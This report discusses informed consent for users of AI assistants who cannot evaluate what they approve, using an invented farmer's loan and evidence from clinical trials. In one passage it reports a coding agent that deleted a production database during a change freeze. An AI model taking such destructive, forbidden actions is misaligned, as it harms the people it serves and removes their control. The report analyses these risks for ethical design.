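# How AI assistants should act for users who cannot evaluate what they consent to

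## What informed consent requires and who cannot give it

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives voluntarily after receiving and understanding the facts that matter to the decision. The requirement developed in medicine and medical research over the twentieth century. It now matters for AI assistants too, because people let them spend money, share personal data and accept contract terms, and many of those people cannot understand the consequences of what they approve. Researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades when running trials among people who have little schooling or do not share a language with them.

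This report uses an invented case as its running example. A farmer who can read only a little asks the voice assistant on her phone to get her a loan for seed. The assistant finds a lender that works entirely through an app and requires access to her phone contacts and mobile-money records (the history of an account she holds with her phone company), as well as authority to debit repayments automatically. The terms fill several screens in a language she barely speaks. They allow the lender to call her contacts if she falls behind, and the debits begin a month after planting, when she will have nothing to sell. The lender uses her records to calculate a credit score by a method it does not publish. Once she says yes, the assistant can finish the application in a minute or so without anything else from her.

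### What consent does

A competent adult can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate her rights, according to the philosophical paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a study of consent to social robots, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) borrow a phrase from legal writing to say that consent "transforms the brawl into the boxing match". Taking money out of the farmer's account, for example, is theft unless she has agreed to it as a loan repayment.

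In medicine, according to Eyal's *Informed Consent* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private sphere is impermissible without her informed consent, even if doctors recommend it and it would do her good. A doctor who intervenes without it may be sued for negligence or battery. Eyal examines seven justifications for the rule and finds gaps in all of them. The two most relevant to the farmer are protection (people usually know their own interests better than a professional does, and care about them more) and autonomy (she is entitled to make her own decisions about her life, even bad ones). An assistant that blocked a ruinous loan might protect her while overriding her autonomy.

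Refusing seems to require less understanding than consenting. In one of Eyal's cases, a capable patient refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts. His refusal is hardly an autonomous choice, yet present medical practice forbids doctors to restrain him and operate. Likewise, if the farmer tells the assistant not to share her contacts, it should comply without first testing her understanding.

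Not every act requires the full consent procedure. A busy nurse who notices that a patient knows nothing about blood draws does not have to explain the remote risks of a clean needle at length. On Eyal's account, the requirements increase with the risk and with how much the decision will shape the person's life. They also increase if the person asking for consent has a conflict of interest and no supervisor. By this standard, setting an alarm requires very little, while taking a loan from a lender with the right to debit the borrower's only account requires much more.

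Contract law requires less than medicine does. A valid contract needs a meeting of minds, but Berzuk and colleagues, writing mainly from Canadian law, explain that courts give buyers much of the responsibility for informing themselves and tend not to release people from bad take-it-or-leave-it terms. People can know even less about their commitments when software agents make contracts for them. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording consent between software agents, cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law under which a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the person behind the agent even if that person is unaware of it. This means a person can owe money under terms she has never heard, though the farmer's own country may well have a different rule.

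### The five elements

Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, set out the five elements into which bioethicists usually divide consent. They call the second "competence" and the last simply "consent". For the seed loan the elements come out like this:

- Disclosure: someone gives the farmer the material facts, meaning those a reasonable person would need in order to choose among the alternatives.
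- Capacity: she is able to make this particular decision.
- Comprehension: she in fact grasps what she has heard, including the date of the first debit.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces or manipulates her into agreeing.
- Authorisation: she gives permission, and knows that she is giving it.

Their fuller list of seven items splits the last element into a decision and an authorisation, and adds a recommendation. The recommendation matters for assistants because software that picks one lender out of several has already made one, even if nobody calls it that.

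Voluntariness is harder to judge than the list suggests. Suppose this lender is the only one who will pay out before the rains. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees, so an offer of credit would not count. Some still hold that a person with no decent alternative does not choose freely. Eyal points out that this view awkwardly implies that a rich patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug could not validly consent to it either.

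Doctors have tended to reduce informed consent to disclosure. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of US physicians connected informed consent with the patient's giving permission, and only 9 percent with the patient's making a choice or stating a preference. A business that puts its terms on a screen above a button makes much the same mistake. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi medical experiments, already required that anyone who joins a study know and grasp enough about it to reach "an understanding and enlightened decision". Beauchamp and Faden also warn that requiring full disclosure and complete understanding would make consent impossible to obtain.

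Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of others' control, intentionally permits something. The second is approval that counts as effective under an institution's rules, whatever those rules are. A mature teenager may give the first and be too young to give the second. The farmer's agreement may well satisfy the lender's rules without being an autonomous authorisation, because she has no idea that her cousin could get a phone call about the debt. They want institutions to model their rules on autonomous authorisation, though they accept that cost and efficiency also count.

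### How an AI agent works

The farmer's assistant is an AI agent, which *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, decides what to do with some independence, and acts towards goals the user has set. It is built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. A surrounding program gives the model a list of tools, which might include tools for reading the contact list, filling in a form or making a payment. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request to use a tool (a tool call), the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another call or a final answer. The seed loan might take a dozen calls, and unless the designers arrange otherwise, the farmer hears only the final answer.

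An approval prompt interrupts this loop. The program holds a tool call and asks the user to allow or deny it, on a screen or, for the farmer, aloud. According to Wang and colleagues, people who deploy agents often have to choose between letting the agent run to the end and making the user approve every step. In one of their cases, from July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder only found out afterwards. In a wider analysis, they sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. Every kind occurred both when users took part in each of the system's contributions and when the agent took the lead. Incident databases collect the cases that reach the press, so we cannot calculate failure rates from these figures, but they suggest that keeping the user involved does not rule out any of the 12 kinds.

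Three parties shape the assistant's actions. The developer trains the model. The deploying business, perhaps the farmer's phone company, builds the model into a product, chooses its tools and decides when the program will ask for approval. The user gives the instruction and bears the consequences. The lender is on the other side of the deal and is not one of these three parties.

Real products are more complicated. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, describes agents that combine a base model with plug-ins, memory and further agents from different contributors. Existing law assigns duties to particular roles, such as provider and deployer, and those roles do not clearly match the contributors to such an agent. This complicates disclosure, the first element of consent. The developer has never seen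 the lender's terms, and the phone company may not know what the lender does with contacts, so it is unclear who could make a full disclosure even if everyone wanted to.

### Three causes of inability

People may be unable to evaluate a choice because they lack the capacity to make it, because they lack knowledge, literacy or a shared language, or because the matter is too opaque for almost any layperson. These causes are easy to confuse, since to an observer each looks like a person agreeing to something they do not understand.

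*Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008, revised 2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes four abilities that nearly all theorists agree capacity involves: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. Appreciation is the least obvious of these. In one of the entry's examples, an elderly woman with gangrenous feet could repeat her surgeons' warning accurately, yet kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. Capacity belongs to a particular decision at a particular time, so someone may be able to choose which seed to plant but not to judge a loan. Any workable account has to count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time.

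English law clearly distinguishes incapacity from ignorance. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity only if she cannot make the decision because of an impairment of, or disturbance in, the mind or brain. She counts as able to understand if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one in simple language or with visual aids. A farmer who cannot read the terms but can follow a spoken account of the debits therefore meets the requirement to understand, and poor reading is not an impairment of the mind in any case.

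When someone does lack capacity, a surrogate, which may be a person or a system, decides for her, guided by what she would have chosen or by what is best for her. The Act still requires whoever decides to encourage her to take part as far as practicable, and to consider her past and present wishes.

Being able to understand something is different from having understood it. Psychiatrists and lawyers already drew this distinction in the 1970s. *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* (Appel, 2024) describes a 1977 survey in which Loren Roth and colleagues found that some competency tests required only the ability to understand risks and benefits, while others required "actual understanding". The gap between the two is common. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a review that excluded patients with cognitive decline, found that many trial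 participants do not understand what they have agreed to.

When people cannot give informed consent because they lack knowledge, literacy or a common language, the remedy is a better explanation. Berzuk and colleagues mention patients who consent to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out an entire organ. A plainer term would prevent that misunderstanding. With AI, the problem is worst for people who first encounter these systems on a phone. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana that give health recommendations over mobile networks, with no clinician in the conversation, to patients who may not know that an AI system is assessing them. They found no systematic study of how patients in sub-Saharan Africa understand such systems, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

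It would be wrong to hand such a person's decision to someone else. Hawkins and Charland call it a serious moral failure to declare a capable person incapable, because doing so takes away her power to direct her own life.

Some risks are hard to explain to the people asked to accept them. Eyal gives the example of research on anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data security breach, a risk few patients could assess reliably. Asking each patient to consent may protect nobody. Eyal suggests legal and technical protections, with a democratic decision about any remaining risk.

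Agents produce many risks of this sort. Jenkins and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to the next. The first restaurant keeps the address permanently. The farmer's assistant could similarly give her contacts to a lender that then turns her down. Technical training may not help much either. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see. Most of what happens to the farmer's data is out of sight.

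Most people who use AI assistants probably fall under the second and third causes. This is an inference. If most adults have capacity for most decisions, incapacity can explain only a minority of the cases in which users approve what they do not understand. Jenkins and colleagues recommend AI literacy programmes tailored to different groups, including older adults and people with limited digital skills. These programmes should help users who lack knowledge, but it is much less clear that they would help anyone judge an unpublished credit score.

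A user can also be unable to evaluate different parts of the same agreement for different reasons. The farmer could understand the date of the first debit if someone told her in her own language. But no explanation will let her work out what the lender can infer from two years of payments, so for that part she needs limits on what the lender may collect and do. An assistant that only explains the loan, or that makes the whole decision for her, will get part of it wrong.

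Research ethics has two models for acting on behalf of someone in her position. In a comprehension check, the assistant would ask her to explain the loan in her own words, go over whatever she missed, and accept her consent only once she could explain it correctly. In a surrogate decision, a relative, a farm adviser or the assistant would accept or refuse the loan for her.

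## How much research participants understand

Comprehension checks and surrogate decisions exist because people agree to things they do not understand. How much these safeguards are needed depends on how often that happens. The best evidence comes from clinical trials, where researchers have for decades asked participants what they thought they had agreed to.

In many clinical trials, chance decides which treatment a participant gets (randomisation), instead of a doctor picking whichever looks best for that patient. Some participants may get a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient, so that researchers can tell whether the real one works. Few people encounter randomisation or placebos outside trials.

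### What people grasp and what they miss

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. It left out studies of patients with cognitive deficits and studies that tested better ways of explaining, so its figures describe ordinary consent procedures. Most groups were adult patients, and 34 were parents or guardians deciding for a child.

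| Component | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Nature of the study (that it is research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Voluntary nature of taking part | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
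| Other treatment available after withdrawing | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| That success is uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

About three quarters of participants knew that they were in a study and could leave it, while only about half understood how the study would decide their treatment. Two thirds counted as understanding the risks, but just over half could name one. Similarly, someone can know that a loan is risky without being able to name a specific risk, such as the lender calling her cousin.

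These are averages for separate components, so they do not show what share of participants understood everything. In any one trial, that share cannot be higher than the share who understood the hardest component.

An average such as 52 percent is also a poor prediction for any particular trial, because results vary enormously between studies. Tam and colleagues found significant differences between studies on every component, and they acknowledge advice to describe such uneven results individually rather than pool them. In the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, understanding of randomisation ranged from 10 percent in an Argentine rheumatology study to 96 percent in one group of a US HIV vaccine study.

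Some of that spread comes from how researchers measured understanding. They questioned some people before they signed anything and others five years afterwards, and in Tam and colleagues' analysis, people questioned later were less likely to name a risk or to understand confidentiality. The wording of questions also affects scores. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found only three instruments with good evidence that they measure understanding accurately and consistently. The most widely used, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, was not among them.

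Participants' understanding needs to be tested, because their own impression of it is unreliable. In the Argentine study, 51 percent of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 percent scored high when tested. *Assessing the quality of informed consent in a resource-limited setting* (Kiguba, Kutyabami and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 600 research participants in Uganda, in which only 6 percent complained of too little information before deciding. That offers little reassurance, since people who have missed something important often can't tell. Being able to consult the consent form doesn't guarantee understanding either. In an Italian study that let participants look up answers in the form, about 97 percent of those who found the relevant passage were right about the benefits, compared with about 35 percent of those who didn't.

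Tam and colleagues expected understanding to improve over time, but they found no significant change in any component over 30 years, or over the two decades after the World Health Organization issued guidelines for good practice in trials. They suggest that understanding may have reached its ceiling, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a gain. A ceiling seems unlikely, given how well participants did in the best individual studies, but the data are not enough to distinguish among the other three explanations.

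*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) set out to update the 2015 pooled analysis, but PLOS ONE retracted it (*Retraction*, 2025), so its estimate should not be used. More recent single studies show much the same pattern as the older ones. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* surveyed 80 men invited into a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80 percent knew the trial's purpose and knew about randomisation. They did better on randomisation than most groups, so people can evidently learn how a trial works. But fewer than half answered correctly about the trial's risks, its unproven nature or insurance.

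### Therapeutic misconception

A participant who mistakes research for treatment designed around her own needs has what bioethicists call a therapeutic misconception. She may have it even if she can repeat every fact on the consent form. In a US rheumatoid arthritis trial, 87 percent of participants said that some people would get a placebo, but only 50 percent thought they could get one themselves. Mandava, Pace and colleagues (2012) cite this trial in *The quality of informed consent*, a review of 47 studies from richer and poorer countries. They treat this gap as a failure of appreciation, like that of the woman with gangrenous feet, though nobody would suggest that half the patients in the trial lacked capacity.

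Tam and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting people as having the misconception if they did not realise that success was uncertain. Over a third of participants had it. Phase I trials give a new drug to a small number of people, mainly to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. Participants in these trials were less likely than others to understand the trial's purpose, but more likely to know about the risks and their freedom to leave.

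A small study from Ireland shows that participants can hold the misconception even when they answer other questions about a trial correctly. In *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, all 15 women in a trial on diabetes in pregnancy said they had known they were joining a clinical trial, and 14 agreed that one of its main purposes was to compare treatments. Yet 13 agreed that all the treatments in it were standard for their condition, and the other two were unsure. The sample is too small to establish a rate, and the researchers used the questionnaire that Faisal and colleagues found weak. Still, the answers contradict each other, and a test that asked only about the trial's purpose would have missed this.

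Misunderstanding a study can endanger participants' health. Iseselo and Tarimo (2024), in *Comprehension of informed consent and voluntary participation in registration cohorts*, interviewed 20 female sex workers in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. The women had joined a group from which researchers planned to recruit for an HIV vaccine trial. Many could explain that the project aimed to develop a vaccine, or why staff kept testing them for pregnancy, but a few expected the vaccine to protect them. One said that once she had it, she would be safe and could earn more by having sex without condoms. The vaccine was experimental, so a participant who acted on that belief could have caught HIV.

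Iseselo and Tarimo judge that the women understood adequately on the whole, and credit regular meetings between staff and participants. The way the interviews were set up favoured good answers, which is a reason to discount this judgement somewhat and to give more weight to the misconceptions that still came out. A research assistant chose interviewees who were likely to have a lot to say about consent, the interviews took place at the project site a year after the women had joined, and the interviewer belonged to the project's internal quality-control team.

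### Knowing you can refuse and being able to

Researchers who survey consent usually ask whether participants know they can refuse or leave, and count the answer as understanding. Whether participants can do so without fear is a question of voluntariness. The clearest evidence that people can understand their rights without feeling free to use them comes from a South African HIV trial in Mandava and colleagues' review, in which 93 percent of the women knew they had the right to quit but 98 percent believed the hospital would not let them. Nearly all of them would have passed a comprehension check on the right to withdraw, and explaining that right again would not have helped them.

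Mandava and colleagues compared consent in richer and poorer countries and found that levels of understanding overlapped almost completely, although many researchers assume that consent is worse in poorer countries. The share of participants who knew a trial's purpose ranged from 10 to 100 percent across studies in richer countries and from 26 to 90 percent in poorer ones. The clearest difference was in whether participants knew that they could refuse or withdraw. More than three quarters knew this in 15 of 18 studies from richer countries, while fewer than half knew it in 5 of 15 studies from poorer countries.

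Tam and colleagues got a similar result with more data. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand randomisation, or that taking part was voluntary and they could withdraw. Their understanding of purpose, risks, benefits and placebo did not differ significantly. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients may not dare to refuse because they fear their doctor's disapproval, in which case a question meant to test knowledge partly measures fear.

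Fear of losing care fits this explanation. Mandava and colleagues report that in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 44 percent of parents said they would lose access to healthcare if they withdrew their child, and only 10 percent of mothers knew they could withdraw at any time. In studies from Britain, Canada and Denmark, between 85 and 98 percent of participants knew that refusing would not affect their care. The Malian numbers should be treated with some caution, because Pietrzykowski and Smilowska list what appear to be the same results but give the 44 percent as the share who *understood* the consequences of withdrawing. The pattern also has clear exceptions. In another Malian malaria vaccine trial, more than 90 percent knew they could leave, and in a South African influenza vaccine trial, 88 percent said that refusing would not affect their usual care.

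Some participants would lose something real by leaving a study. The Tanzanian women said that they had joined freely and that nobody would punish them for stopping. They also said, correctly, that they would lose the health insurance, free condoms and medical check-ups that came with the study. Most philosophers would not call this coercion, but the freedom to leave was worth less to these women than it would have been to someone who could get the same things elsewhere. Access to check-ups and condoms outside the study would have changed that, while a better explanation would not.

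Most of the pressure participants report comes from their circumstances rather than from other people, in both rich and poor countries. In one US study, 75 percent of cancer patients felt pressure from their advancing disease, while 9 percent felt it from their families and 7 percent from a clinician. In a Ugandan malaria trial, 58 percent of parents felt pressure from their child's illness and 15 percent from other people. The approaching rains put similar pressure on the farmer.

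Another way to assess voluntariness is to count how many people say no. Patterson, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Informed consent rates for neonatal randomized controlled trials*, did this for 200 trials on newborn babies. In the median trial in low- and lower-middle-income countries, 95.6 percent of the parents approached agreed to take part, compared with 82.7 percent in high-income countries. The comparison between trials with and without a placebo is more revealing, because the median consent rate in high-income countries fell from 86 percent without a placebo to 70 percent with one, while in poorer countries it stayed at about 95.5 percent.

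If parents understood that their baby might get a dummy treatment, and felt free to object, at least a few more of them would probably refuse. Patterson and colleagues see the figures as a serious warning about how well trials protect vulnerable families. But consent rates are indirect evidence. Parents may not have understood what a placebo was, may have been afraid to refuse, or may have reasonably decided that a trial offered better care than they could get outside it. India also accounts for a large share of the trials in poorer countries. For trials of medical devices, the difference between the two groups of countries was not statistically significant.

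Little research exists on what staff and parents say to each other in these conversations. *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research* (Paramasivan, Davies and colleagues, 2021) found 80 studies on research ethics in India. Most tested what people knew, few looked at how doctors actually obtain consent, and only three took place entirely in rural areas.

### Is schooling the cause?

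The usual explanation for poor understanding is that participants in poorer countries have had little education and no experience of research. Some evidence supports this. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, groups with less schooling were less likely to understand the nature of the study, placebo, randomisation and their freedom to withdraw. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska cite studies from Botswana, Mali and the United States in which better-educated participants understood more.

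However, educated people in wealthy countries often misunderstand research too, which suggests that schooling is not the main cause. In a US cancer study of 50 patients, half of whom had a degree of some kind, all knew they were in research, but only 20 percent understood that the benefit was uncertain and that taking part brought extra risk. In a South Korean study of 291 people, 71 percent had been to college, but just under half understood randomisation. Among Canadian patients, four fifths of whom had at least finished high school, between 13 and 49 percent understood placebos, depending on the trial. Mandava and colleagues also list six studies from richer countries in which fewer than half of participants understood randomisation when researchers asked them months or years later.

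The Malian vaccine trial with the better results shows the reverse. Most parents gave a fingerprint in place of a signature, and literacy across the sites ranged from 3 to 17 percent. Yet 90 percent understood randomisation, and the researchers found that literacy made no significant difference to understanding. This result probably overstates how well the consent procedure worked, because staff had originally designed the questionnaire to teach participants and gave it right after the consent discussion. Still, it shows that people who cannot read can learn how a trial works.

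Language seems to matter separately from national wealth. In US trials on childhood cancer, 90 percent of English-speaking parents from the ethnic majority knew that they could withdraw their child. Among English-speaking minority parents it was 78 percent, and among minority parents who did not speak English it was 60 percent. All of these families were in one of the richest countries in the world, and the largest gap was between those who shared a language with the hospital and those who did not. (The groups surely differed in other ways too, such as income and trust in doctors.)

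Translation alone may not be enough for participants to understand what they consent to. Busisiwe, Seeley and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond translations, perspectives for researchers to consider to enhance comprehension*, reviewed 50 studies on consent in sub-Saharan Africa. They point to badly designed documents, terms with no good local equivalent, and consent rules written for individuals in places where families or communities share in decisions. *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial* found that, in a South African trial, better consent was associated with participants' education and the experience of the staff obtaining it.

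In Tam and colleagues' analysis, critically ill patients were less likely than others to understand the benefits of a study or to name at least one risk. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to understand the nature of a study and their right to leave, which is a reason not to assume that age predicts confusion.

Lack of schooling is therefore at best a partial cause of poor understanding. Tam and colleagues compared whole groups of participants, and groups with little schooling may also have had rushed staff or poor translations, so education may not explain all of the effect they found. A designer who assumed that only uneducated users have trouble understanding would miss many of the people who need help.

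### From trials to assistants

Participants more readily understand that they are in a study, and what it is for, than how it works or what could go wrong. This pattern seems the most likely finding to carry over to AI assistants. The farmer will probably know that she is borrowing money for seed, but she is much less likely to know how the lender calculates her score or what it may do with her contacts. An assistant that asked only "Do you want this loan?" would be testing the part she is most likely to understand already.

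Therapeutic misconception may have a counterpart too. A patient assumes that a doctor chose the treatment for her benefit, and the farmer could easily assume that her assistant found the lender that suits her best. If the phone company earns a commission from that lender, she is wrong about the kind of recommendation she is getting, even if she understands every term of the loan. This is a guess from the trial evidence, but a product team could test it by asking users why they think the assistant picked an offer.

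The South African result matters for refusal because telling a user she may say no does little if she expects to be punished for it. If a phone company runs both a farmer's assistant and her mobile-money account, she might well wonder what will happen to the account if she turns down a loan from the company's partner.

The percentages do not carry over to users of AI assistants. Trial participants usually have trained staff to explain the study and answer questions, and handouts that an ethics committee has reviewed. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that trial participants are probably better informed than patients in ordinary care for such reasons, and the argument is stronger when the comparison is with someone tapping through screens alone. Even with staff present, 10 percent of the Canadian patients said they had been afraid to ask questions.

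However, much of what people ask an assistant to do is far simpler than a randomised trial. Most users will understand a small purchase, such as a bag of seed. The trial evidence is most relevant to agreements like the farmer's loan, where the purpose is obvious and the danger comes from how the arrangement works.

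## Whether consent needs understanding, and what an assistant must disclose

About half of trial participants do not understand that chance will decide their treatment, and philosophers disagree about whether such people have given valid consent, meaning consent that really does permit what follows. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, describe a "standard view", on which consent is valid only if the person understands whatever the researcher has a duty to tell her. The major codes of research ethics take this view, and most scholars defend some version of it. Together with the evidence on understanding, it leads to an uncomfortable argument:

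1. Consent is valid only if the person understands what the researcher must disclose.
2. Many participants do not understand it.
3. It is seriously wrong to experiment on competent adults without their valid consent.
4. So many trials now under way are seriously wrong and ought to stop.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. Millum and Bromwich cite a study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, who asked a panel of experts which facts a person must understand before joining a biobank (a store of samples for research). After agreeing on a list, the experts learned that a third of potential participants had missed at least one fact on it, even after a review and a retest. For several of the facts, over 30 percent of the panel would not turn away people who had missed them.

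Defenders of the standard view can reply that the experts were inconsistent. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* holds that the basic meaning of informed consent is autonomous authorisation, and it is hard to see how someone can autonomously authorise a risk she has never understood. The standard view also requires less than it may seem to, since on a charitable reading participants need only a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

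Millum and Bromwich object with two cases. In both, a researcher tells a participant about a drug's risks A and B and warns that there may be others. The participant's consent seems valid if nobody yet knows about a third risk, C, but invalid if the researcher knows about C and keeps quiet. He understands the same things in both cases, so his understanding cannot explain the difference. A defender of the understanding requirement could reply that the participant must understand everything the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. But the defender then needs a new reason for requiring understanding, because one researcher may know far more or far less than a participant needs to protect himself.

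This objection shows that hiding a risk can by itself invalidate consent, but not that a person can validly accept a large, known risk she has failed to understand.

### Is it enough to disclose?

Several later attempts to rethink consent drew on an argument that the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan published in *The Lancet* in 2003. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) argues that the standard view treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard. He thinks researchers must disclose information and should hope that participants understand it. He also objects that the standard view makes investigators wholly responsible for participants' comprehension.

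Sreenivasan limits his argument to trials that have passed ethics review, are beyond Phase I and offer participants expected benefits that outweigh their risks, without counting any benefit to others. He reasons that understanding helps people protect their interests, but that in these trials an independent committee has already done so.

Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that almost no trials qualify. Even a trial comparing two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that serve only the research, so it is a little riskier than ordinary care. Extending the argument to all low-risk trials would remove its justification, because the participant's interests would no longer be fully protected. Bromwich still thinks Sreenivasan was right to treat the duty to disclose as separate from whether the participant understands, and Millum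 and Bromwich build on that distinction.

On their account, disclosure prevents one person from controlling another's decision by controlling what he knows. A researcher must therefore disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in a form he can follow. If she explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls what he learns just as she would by not telling him.

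The person consenting has to understand much less: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. If a patient mishears a request to draw blood as a question about the traffic and says "yes", he has not consented to the blood draw. But he can consent to one without knowing its risks, much as someone can lend a car without asking why the borrower wants it.

Millum and Bromwich argue that researchers must do more than get valid consent. They also have a duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Without this duty, their view might look dangerously permissive. They imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that would implant a device in his brain. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, but probably not how risky that is. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him seems wrong, because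 even if his consent is valid, the doctor should make sure he understands before she goes ahead.

Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) describes a medic who finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Pulling him out carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would allow a safe rescue, but with a 10 percent chance that the shelter collapses and kills him first. Propping up the shelter would crush his foot. The two share no language, so the medic mimes moving him, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty argues that this is not valid consent because the refugee does not know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives, even though the medic has hidden nothing and he knows she proposes to move him. On his view, the medic must act in the refugee's best interests and cannot use the thumbs-up to justify moving him.

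Millum and Bromwich could answer that the duty of care already tells the medic to do this. The disagreement would then be mostly about whether to call the thumbs-up valid consent. That still matters for an assistant, because a company that regards the "yes" as valid will be tempted to think its responsibility ends there. For serious harms, Dougherty's position seems safer to build on.

### Fairness and communication

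In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Miller and Wertheimer propose judging consent by whether the parties treat each other fairly. They want fairness for researchers as well as participants, so they argue that researchers need fair notice of when they may rely on a "yes" and that there are reasonable limits to how far they must go to ensure understanding.

Miller and Wertheimer compare two trials for depression, which the director of PRIM&R, a research ethics organisation, describes in detail in *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*. One trial randomly assigns patients to two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. Despite a clear explanation, some patients wrongly believe that a doctor will choose their treatment. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to exclude these patients, who want to join and lose little by it.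 The other trial compares an experimental drug with a placebo. There the same mistake invalidates consent, because the patient does not realise that she might receive no active treatment.

PRIM&R's director doubts that risk should decide how much it matters that people know they are in research, since respect seems to require that they know even when the risk is small. Jansen (2022) raises another difficulty in *Two Models of Informed Consent*. Suppose a willing participant has had a fair chance to learn about a trial but does not want to, and the researcher knows this. If the researcher should not enrol her, consent requires more than a fair opportunity to learn. Miller and Wertheimer can reply that fairness demands more when more is at stake, so a researcher should insist on understanding in a dangerous trial. This reply works less well for a harmless trial, where Miller and Wertheimer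 would probably accept the uninformed "yes" and their critics would not.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a way of waiving particular obligations, prohibitions and rights within limits. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the rule against cutting her, but only for that surgeon and that purpose. Manson and O'Neill start from communication, and they criticise the habit of picturing information as a substance that flows from one person to another, because that picture hides what the speaker and listener are doing. On their view, a consent form can contain every fact and still fail as communication.

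However, as Dougherty concludes, if consent requires successful communication, then widespread misunderstanding makes a great deal of consent invalid. The standard view has the same problem. Manson and O'Neill can soften this conclusion, because they hold that consent can never be fully specific or explicit and that more detail is not always better. If so, a patient has to understand the waiver she is making, but not every fact on the form. They also see value in disclosure that a patient understands poorly, because she may reasonably infer from it that the clinician "is not trying to hide anything".

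### What the farmer must hear

None of these philosophers wrote about loans arranged by software, but their views have fairly clear implications for the farmer's assistant.

| View | What the farmer must understand | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Every important term, at least roughly | Explain until she understands, and otherwise not apply |
| Sreenivasan | That she is agreeing, and a basic description of the loan | Take reasonable steps to explain; rely on an ignorant "yes" only if someone independent has judged the loan good for her |
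| Millum and Bromwich | That she is giving permission, how to refuse, and what the lender may then do | Tell her every relevant fact it has that she would expect to hear, in words she can follow |
| Dougherty | The loan's main risks and benefits, and the alternatives | Put her in a good position to choose, and not rely on her "yes" if she still misses these |
| Miller and Wertheimer | More than for a safe purchase, because she could lose a lot | Match its efforts to the risk |
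| Manson and O'Neill | Which rights she is setting aside, for whom and within what limits | Make an honest, relevant and intelligible request |

The views differ less over the seed loan than over clinical trials. Millum and Bromwich ask for little understanding of a trial because the risks of a drug are separate from the act of taking it. But many of the loan's dangers are things the borrower would permit the lender to do. The lender may read her contacts, call them and take money from her account, so she must know about all of this even on the most minimal view. She arguably must also know the date and size of the debits, since Millum and Bromwich note that a patient who agrees to a blood draw has not agreed to lose two pints.

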